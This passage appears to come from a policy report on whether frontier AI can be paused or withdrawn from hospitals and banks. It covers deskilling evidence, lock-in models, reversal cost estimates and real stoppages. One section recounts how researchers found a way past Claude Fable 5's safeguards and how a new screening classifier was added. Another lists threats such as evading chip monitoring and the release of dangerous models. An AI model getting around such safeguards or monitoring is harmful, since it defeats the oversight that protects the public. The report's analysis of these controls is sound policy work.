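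These rules were also written for the failure of a supplier, which differs from a pause. A bank might satisfy its regulator with a plan to move from OpenAI's model to Google's. That plan would work if OpenAI had an outage or a government withdrew one model, but not if the government withdrew all frontier models from banking. The bank would then need people, older software or a less capable model that the ban did not cover. The Bank of England will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). However, the test concerns cyber incidents, so a bank could do well in it even if it had never tried to work for a day without its own AI.

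## When would dependence make reversal impossible?

Dependence alone would rarely make reversal impossible. A hospital or a bank could nearly always go back to working without AI eventually, if some people still knew how to do the work and could teach the rest. More likely, going back would become so slow or expensive that no government would order it. For a short pause, that would have much the same effect as reversal being impossible. If a bank needed a year to retrain its staff, a 90-day withdrawal of AI would end long before the bank had adjusted.

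People who call dependence irreversible can mean three things. They may mean that reversal is impossible because no amount of time or money would restore the earlier state, as when thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model. They may mean that reversal is possible but would do serious damage, as when a hospital could rehire staff and rebuild old systems, but patients would be harmed in the meantime. Or they may mean that reversal is manageable but politically blocked, as when organisations could cope but users, companies or officials prevent it. Legal power does not settle which of these applies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a government may have every right to stop a system and still have no workable alternative to it.

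All three are mainly obstacles to withdrawal. A hold on new releases could remain possible long after withdrawal had become unthinkable.

### Theories of lock-in

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct. A narrow pause is meant to avoid his dilemma by giving auditors time to gather information while change is still easy, which helps only if they learn faster than dependence grows.

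The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 article how a technology can become hard to displace even if it is not the best one. In his model, people choose one after another between technologies A and B. Each person gets a fixed benefit from the technology itself, plus a bonus *r* for every earlier adopter, because a popular technology tends to have better support and more compatible products. Someone who would otherwise prefer B by an amount *d* will choose A once A's lead in adopters exceeds *d*/*r*. After that everybody chooses A, even if it got ahead through a few early accidents. A government could still reverse this lock-in by paying people to choose B, but the necessary subsidy grows with A's lead.

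*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's equation to AI. The benefit of using AI becomes its success rate divided by the effort it takes, plus the same bonus for other people's adoption. Past some level of adoption, the success rate falls because errors spread and people lose the ability to catch them. People might then keep using AI because everyone else does, despite worse results. One hospital can't escape this by itself, but an order to a whole sector would remove the bonus for everyone at once.

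Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need human workers, and that this need weakens as AI takes over the work. Competition speeds up the handover because organisations that refuse to hand work to AI fall behind. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to replace them. For example, a country might train fewer radiologists years before any AI could do the job alone.

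Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that strengthens the trend and leaves out conflict and organised opposition, which have often changed the course of earlier technologies. This matters for a pause because a serious AI failure in hospitals could make withdrawal politically easier even while heavy use was making it more expensive.

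### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. They switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies,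 so inexperience does not explain the fall. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. The fall may reflect this heavier workload. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably spots growths for them. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent. A withdrawal would test those skills. In their reply to the letter, the Polish researchers said they had meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle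 the matter.

A Norwegian trial came closer to imitating a withdrawal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a similar tool, while they used it and after they lost access to it. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

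| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in the Polish doctors' unaided work may be temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days.

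This is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Neither study followed doctors through many years of routine use, when skill loss would probably be greatest.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, therefore treats skill loss as an early signal from a single study. The colonoscopy tools are also specialised image detectors, and how much a clinician forgets after several years of letting a frontier model summarise patients' records is still largely a guess.

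### Forgetting and relearning

Whether people can return to unaided work may depend more on how fast they relearn skills than on how fast they forget them. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) reaches this result with a mathematical model. Each person either works alone and earns a payoff equal to their skill level, between 0 and 1, or uses AI and earns a fixed benefit *b*. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and decays towards 0 with AI use. People tend to copy others who earn more.

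In the simplest version of the model, a population of experts adopts AI only if *b* is greater than 1, meaning that AI-assisted work beats expert work. Going back is harder because people who give up AI after long use start with almost no skill, and others will imitate them only if they improve enough before returning to AI. The population returns to unaided work only if *b* is below roughly *ρ*/(1 + *ρ*), where *ρ* is twice the speed of relearning divided by how often people reconsider using AI. With *ρ* at 0.4, a more exact calculation puts the threshold at 0.32. For any *b* between 0.32 and 1, people who already rely on AI will stay with it, even though they would do better as experts without it.

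Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold to 0.49, which makes return easier. The speed of forgetting affects how quickly people get stuck, but not the threshold. In one simulation, a temporary boost to AI's benefit left the population dependent after about 17 rounds of reconsidering, or four months if people reconsider once a week. Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the four months are an illustration rather than a forecast.

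The model describes people who return by choice. A mandatory withdrawal would make everyone practise at the same time, and nobody would have to compete with AI users while relearning. On these assumptions, skills would recover if the withdrawal lasted long enough.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026), another theoretical model, is much more pessimistic. It assumes that the speed of relearning depends on how much skill is left, so a society that has lost nearly all of a skill recovers almost none of it. The two models differ on whether people can learn from scratch. In a hospital, that probably depends on whether experienced staff are still there to supervise beginners. Spreading a skill from the one department that still has it is hard, but recovering one that nobody has may be close to impossible.

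### What else makes return harder?

Skilled staff are of limited use if the organisation has scrapped the system they used to work with. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, gives the example of a bank that replaces its rule-based software for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. If the bank keeps the old software working, it can switch back. If it has dismantled the software and has no other way to do the monitoring, Shelby calls the dependency "irreducible", because losing the model means losing the service. Reversal would still be possible, though very costly, because the bank could rebuild the rules, but it could hardly do so within a 90-day pause.

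Organisations also redesign jobs around AI and stop replacing people who leave. In a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the scan-reading workload by 44%. If a screening programme reduced its staff to match, the remaining radiologists would have to do about 80% more readings to return to the old method. Training new radiologists takes years. AI support also raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, so withdrawing it would mean detecting fewer cancers even with a full staff.

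Commitment can also be financial. Barnett notes that investors are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and he expects AI companies to lobby against restraint. Long-lived, expensive infrastructure of this kind creates inertia, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks. A government that has subsidised the data centres, or built its own services on them, would share the losses. But investors' losses don't prevent a hospital from working by hand, so their resistance mostly makes an affordable reversal politically impossible.

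Users may also resist a pause, especially if AI saves them tedious work or has become a personal companion. Barnett thinks job losses and misuse could instead increase public support for one. A short pause with a fixed end would presumably meet less resistance than an open-ended one.

Cyber-defence is the most difficult case, because attackers would keep their AI. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned that frontier models can already do more than a skilled human in cyber operations, faster and more cheaply, as Shelby reports. Restoring the earlier level of safety may be impossible, however much training or spare staff a bank has.

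### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett's *The Closing Window* gives the most systematic classification of what can and can't be undone. It identifies 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI development and rates how reversible each would be. The restraint he has in mind would ban training above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and let countries check one another's compliance.

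| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Someone finds ways to evade chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | Training gets more efficient; new methods need far less computing power | Developers can train across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Developers train a catastrophically dangerous model, release one, or release one that runs autonomously | | |
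| Politics | | Society depends on AI and the public supports it; power shifts between countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; enforcement is weak |

The "almost impossible" ratings mostly concern things that people can copy or cannot unlearn. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary portable drive, and nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. Barnett counts a model as released when someone publishes or steals its parameters. A developer that only sells access through its own servers can still switch the model off for customers. Knowledge of efficient training methods spreads similarly. The computing power needed for a given capability falls by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year.

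He rates societal dependence only as "difficult" and attributes it to no single cause. He thinks that dependence and the influence of AI companies make each other worse, so that influence, which he rates "reversible", could help to entrench dependence. The ratings are his own judgements, and he offers no measurements to support them.

A government that can't do everything should probably worry first about the release of dangerous models, because a mistaken release can't be reversed, whereas a hospital that has become too dependent on AI can still recover, though with losses.

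Barnett finds no clear points of no return because nobody knows, for instance, how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict a model's capabilities before training it. A hospital can test its dependence on AI more easily, by switching the AI off for an afternoon and observing the effects.

### Replacement and rehearsal

Organisations sometimes remove technology they depend on heavily. In July 2020 the British government told mobile operators to stop buying 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei after the end of that year, and to remove all of it from their networks by the end of 2027. In this report's terms, that was a freeze followed by a withdrawal. But the operators had seven years, and they could buy similar equipment from Ericsson or Nokia. Banks would have neither advantage if a government withdrew all frontier models for 90 days.

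Institutions can revive skills too. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars, then resumed in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. Merchant fleet officers had kept learning the skill, so plenty of people still knew it.

Both examples count against the claim that dependence is generally irreversible. But they offer little help with a short pause, when an organisation needs a fallback that works on the first day. Shelby's rule is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" unless people staff it, stay competent at it and use it often enough to keep it working.

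A bank that uses an AI assistant to answer customers can withdraw it tomorrow if its contact centre is still large enough to take every call. But if the assistant works well for two years, someone will probably propose cutting the contact centre, and each cut would save money while making withdrawal harder. A regulator could slow this process by requiring the bank to run without the assistant at regular intervals. In the model from *The enrichment paradox*, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more human capability than having no such rule. The figure comes from equations, not workplace data, but a rule of one AI-free day a week would be simple to try.

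### What to track

Figures on uptake are a poor guide to whether an organisation can go back. In Lambiotte's simulations, two populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill could end up in opposite states, depending on who held the skill. In one set of runs, skill among people who still worked without AI had about three times as much influence on the outcome as the same amount among AI users. It would be more informative to track the following:

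| Indicator | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Return time | Switch off the AI in a drill and time how long staff take to reach an acceptable standard | Longer than the notice a pause would give |
| Manual capacity | Count how much of the normal workload staff can handle in the drill | Urgent work starts to queue |
| Unaided performance | Record results with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend | Unaided results fall while assisted results hold steady |
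| Relearning time | Retest staff after days and weeks without AI | Little improvement |
| Remaining expertise | Count staff who regularly work without AI and can teach others | Only people close to retirement are left |
| State of the old system | Run it on current data | Nobody can operate or repair it |
| Switching time | Move the task to another supplier's model and test the results | Longer than the service can be down |

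Return time is probably the most useful of these, because it combines the effects of lost skills, missing staff and dismantled systems in one number. The drill must be realistic, because it will understate return time if managers announce it weeks ahead and bring in extra people. A hospital should start with simulated cases or low-risk work to avoid harming patients. Changes in return time also matter. If a bank needed two days to return to manual work last year and needs two weeks now, it is losing the ability to withdraw its AI, even if its contingency plan hasn't changed.

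## What happened when frontier models were actually stopped or delayed?

In the four best-documented cases of a government interrupting access to a frontier model, most users seem to have coped, largely because they could switch to something nearly as good. No government has yet withdrawn every frontier model from a country's hospitals or banks, so these cases are much better evidence about less disruptive pauses than about more disruptive ones.

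Stops of any kind are unusual. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify some 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The same model underlies Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the US government about the release several times and heard no objection. On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, warned officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

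Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A written order followed at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m., about a day after Amazon's warning.

The order, an export-control directive from the Commerce Department, barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. When Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How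 the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### Was the suspension justified?

The government feared that attackers could get past the safeguards and use the model's hacking abilities. Nolan (2026) also cites reports that officials were concerned about unauthorised Chinese access. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that the weakness was narrow. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

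Anthropic later tested weaker models, including its Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could reproduce the most worrying part. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but cybersecurity experts outside the company made a similar point in an open letter. If they were right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model.

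Officials still had a reasonable case for acting. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, pointed out in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous for general release without safeguards. An easy way around those safeguards could therefore pose a serious threat. On the first evening, officials may not have known whether the weakness was narrow or broad. Stopping first and testing afterwards makes some sense then, particularly since thousands of hours of testing before release had not prevented the problem.

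### How the suspension ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they worked with several agencies, including CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). The company argued that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA disagreed and asked for more, according to the US official who spoke to Axios.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so users got back a slightly less useful product.

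On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on 1 July. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and collaborate with the government on future releases.

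CAISI's judgement matters most here, but the accounts of it are secondhand. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That is consistent with CAISI rejecting the first repair, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but it leaves some doubt about how much safer the model was after 19 days.

The suspension still came closer to an audit pause than anything else on record. Government testers examined a specific weakness, rejected one repair and accepted another. They could move quickly because they had only one problem to solve. However, nobody had published a rule for restarting the models, and they returned only after the heads of various agencies approved the changes.

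### GPT-5.6 waits for approval

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, though no order required it to.

On 26 June about 20 companies, each approved by the government, got preview access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not on such strict terms. It released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, Axios' *OpenAI releases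 GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

The 13-day hold applied to a new release, so customers could keep using GPT-5.5 in the meantime. OpenAI complained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government approval keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems against attack. This is a fair objection to a long hold, but 13 days is short compared with the time a hospital or bank usually takes to adopt new software.

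Even a hold on a model's release can take access away from early testers. One tester, the chief executive of the chatbot company T3 Chat, wrote, presumably as a joke, of beginning to "go insane" after losing access to GPT-5.6. A preview is a poor basis for important work if a government can cut it short.

### What did Fable 5's users lose?

The best measurement comes from programmers' work on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied pull requests there. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and it is merged if accepted. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can record which model helped, so Hua could tell who had used Fable 5.

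The study compared 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. It measured whether the Fable 5 users' results changed relative to the other group's when they lost the model and when they got it back. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a public holiday.

The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are compatible with no effect. The group also did not visibly slow down. Its members opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

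Most of the group had moved to the next-best model. Before the suspension, 82.3% of the group's pull requests that credited Claude named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability, against 80.0% for Fable 5. In the two weeks after access returned, only 26.9% named Fable 5, although Anthropic was limiting its use for part of that time and had just released another model, Sonnet 5.

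The merge rate could easily miss real losses. More than 90% of the group's pull requests were merged anyway, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged 95% of the accepted ones themselves, so a merge mainly shows that the developer was satisfied with their own work. Hua could not measure time saved. The main estimate also leaves out most of the group's work, because few pull requests name a model. Some developers may have switched to a rival company's tool without this showing up in the data.

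The timing is an even bigger limitation. Fable 5 was three days old, and nobody had cut staff or scrapped an older system because of it. Anthropic's other models also remained available. Hua therefore measured the effect of losing a new model while keeping a slightly weaker one from the same supplier. That is very different from a hospital losing every frontier model after relying on AI summaries for two years.

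Evidence on the commercial effects is thinner. The *Financial Times* article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the restrictions, but has since rebounded. A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Anthropic's share rose from 19.1% the week before Fable 5's release to 20.7% the week of the release, then fell to 17.6% two weeks later. A strong Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, came out four days after the suspension began, so it is unclear from these figures whether the suspension or the new model caused the decline.

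The suspension may have changed customers' plans more than their output. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, reported that companies, particularly in Europe, had come to doubt whether they could rely on American frontier models for anything essential, and that more US companies were discussing open-source models. This is a journalist's impression, and the companies may not follow through.

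Programmers can change models more easily than most other users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check, before switching, whether validation procedures, promises to customers or sector rules required a review. A bank might therefore need weeks before it could use even a good substitute.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

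On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order to stop OpenAI processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its objections included the way OpenAI had collected training data and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users almost at once. It restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

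The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They tracked the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries, using the same difference-in-differences method as Hua. Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

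Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined whether Italians found ways around the ban. They combined data from other countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. Compared with this estimate, Italians' use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose significantly, based on Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. They concluded that people adapted quickly but lost working time finding a workaround.

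The 50% figure is weak evidence of lasting harm. It covers two days in the week before Easter, when holiday plans may differ between countries. ChatGPT was only four months old, and it is hard to believe that Italian developers already owed half their output to it. GitHub data don't show who used ChatGPT, so the study compared countries rather than users and non-users.

Later studies of the same ban found smaller and partly opposite effects. Kreitmeir and Raschky's own later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian developers briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Hua notes that the experienced developers' overall output did not change. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues compared 88,022 developers in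 Italy, France and Portugal and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%.

These results are hard to reconcile, partly because the researchers measured different kinds of work over different periods. At most, they show that a sudden ban can disrupt work for a few days and that the effects over several weeks were modest. Italians could still use alternatives, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GitHub Copilot coding assistant, and few organisations had built anything important on ChatGPT in 2023.

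### Removing Claude from the US military

Of these users, only the US Defense Department had to remove a frontier model from systems where it was already established. The reason was a contract dispute. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025 but refused to let it use Claude for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

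In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). In early March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The deadline was therefore 2 September.

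Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June, about 100 days after the order, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single AI provider. The department had an incentive to make the removal look easy, and it didn't say how difficult the remaining workflows would be to move. They may be harder, because organisations often move the simplest tasks first.

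The removal of Claude seems to have run past its deadline. A federal appeals court ruled in the department's favour on 25 September, and the Associated Press wrote that the decision allowed the department to "continue to remove" Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The government also kept using Anthropic's most capable models where it considered them valuable. According to the Center for AI Safety, the *Financial Times* reported in June that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. Later that month, federal agencies were among those that regained access to Mythos 5. These cases show how hard it is for a government to give up a model when it sees no equal substitute.

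The courts have disagreed about the policy. The department had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful because the department had used it to punish Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the department's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). That ruling came more than six months after the removal order, so a 90-day pause could easily end before a court decides whether it was legal.

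### Speed, substitutes and evasion

| Case | Type of pause | How fast it took effect | Length | What users could turn to | Signs of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Withdrawal | Under five hours after the written order | 19 days | Opus 4.8 and rivals' models | Almost no recorded use in Hua's data |
| GPT-5.6 | Hold on a new release | Before launch | 13 days | GPT-5.5 and rivals' models | None reported |
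| ChatGPT in Italy | Withdrawal in one country | Almost at once | Four weeks | Bing and GitHub Copilot | More use of tools for bypassing blocks |
| Claude in US defence | Withdrawal in one sector | Up to 180 days allowed | No end date | Rivals' models | Reported NSA use of Mythos |

A developer can switch off a model in hours, but customers need far longer to adapt. The Defense Department had money, rival suppliers and 180 days' notice, but still took around 100 days to move two-thirds of its work. If Claude had instead been withdrawn for 90 days, the department might still have been moving work to other models when Claude returned. A government that wants a short pause in a critical sector would therefore have to give notice well before the pause starts, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

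Other capable models remained available in all four cases, which probably did more than anything else to limit the damage. Their availability also limits what a pause can achieve, because if a regulator withdraws one model over auditors' doubts, users may move to another that nobody has audited. On OpenRouter, GLM-5.2 went from nothing to 6.7% of traffic within two weeks of its release. Withdrawing every frontier model would prevent this switching, but it would also remove the substitutes that made these stops bearable.

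How easily users can evade a block depends largely on where it applies. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off worldwide, so users could not get around the block by pretending to be in another country. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT only in Italy, so users there could still reach it through a foreign server. A pause limited to hospitals or banks would be even easier to evade than the Italian ban, because the models would remain available to everyone else in the country.

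## What would a halt cost hospitals, banks and other critical services?

A month without new frontier models would cost most hospitals and banks little. Losing the models they already use for that long could be a nuisance or cost millions of dollars, depending mainly on whether they have a substitute ready. Nobody has measured the cost of halting frontier AI across a whole sector, so an estimate has to start with one organisation and its tasks.

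### Estimating the cost of a withdrawal

The total cost of a withdrawal to one organisation is roughly

*D* × *N* × *s* × *v* × (1 − *r*) + *C*

where *D* is the length of the pause in days, *N* is the number of tasks a day, *s* is the share of them done with the halted model, and *v* is the value the model adds to each. A substitute recovers a part *r* of that value, and *C* is the one-off cost of switching to it.

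In a hypothetical hospital group, clinicians write 10,000 notes a day, 60% of them with an AI scribe. The scribe saves 10 minutes a note, and an hour of a clinician's time costs $60. If a regulator withdraws the scribe and there is no substitute, clinicians spend an extra 1,000 hours a day on those 6,000 notes, at a cost of $60,000. If an older model recovers 80% of the saving, the loss falls to $12,000 a day. Over 30 days, the group loses $1.8 million without a substitute and $360,000 with the older model, before the cost of switching.

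Whether switching to the older model saves money depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose it costs $500,000 to test the model and connect it to the records, and that this takes 20 days, during which clinicians type everything. The group then loses $1.2 million in the first 20 days and $120,000 in the last 10, for a total of $1.82 million including the cost of switching. Having clinicians type for the whole month would cost slightly less. Over 90 days, the same switch would cut the total cost from $5.4 million to $2.54 million. A short withdrawal therefore gives a hospital little reason to look for a substitute if it doesn't already have one.

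The assumed saving of ten minutes a note is probably far too high. The study of US clinicians described earlier found a saving of 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours. If they saw 16 patients in that time, the scribe saved about one minute a note, and the hypothetical group would lose $6,000 a day instead of $60,000. A regulator that relied on optimistic claims about time saved could overestimate the cost tenfold.

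The method works less well for banks, because a few of their tasks matter much more than the rest. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Missing one such transfer would cost as much as 25 days of extra typing at the invented hospital group, even on the generous assumption. A bank would need to estimate its rare, large losses separately from the time its staff save on emails and code.

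### What the sum leaves out

The estimate values a clinician's time at $60 an hour, but a patient who doesn't get an appointment may lose much more. If clinicians' hours are fixed, 1,000 hours of extra typing displaces 3,000 appointments of 20 minutes each. At one minute a note, the typing takes 100 hours and displaces 300 appointments. Some of those patients will wait a week, while others will get worse. If clinicians type in the evening instead, the hospital's accounts may show no loss, because the clinicians bear it.

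Errors during the switch are also missing. Clinicians who have used one scribe for a year may know its usual mistakes, such as confusing two drugs with similar names. A substitute will make different mistakes, which clinicians may miss at first. But a scribe that is switched off can't invent symptoms, so a full account would subtract the harm that a withdrawal prevents.

The formula also treats each organisation separately and assumes that costs stop when the pause ends. Neither assumption is safe for services that depend closely on one another.

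### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations lost important systems within a few days in November 2026. None of these outages came from withdrawing AI, but they help show what a sudden interruption does. The table lists the main cases, mostly from the Associated Press overview *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

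| Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot | A failed server upgrade, traced to a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | The network behind air traffic control | Two incompatible types of router, according to its contractor |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Online banking and transfers | A software bug in hardware on the bank's premises |
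| Apple, 17 November | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | An internal network for classified messages | Routine maintenance, according to the NSA; security patches, according to the intelligence director |

Officials blamed AI for only some of the outages, and only indirectly. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and organisations were rushing to install the patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, had failed to restart after patching. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched patches to the banking outages (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, likewise blamed AI-related security patching for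 recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

JPMorgan did not mention patches in its explanation, although a hurried patch could have introduced the bug. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, but did not say what its network fix was for. The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, described an ordinary engineering fault in which an upgrade from copper to fibre had made the clash between the routers worse, and the routers flooded the network with messages. So the claim that AI-found flaws caused the whole series of outages goes well beyond the evidence.

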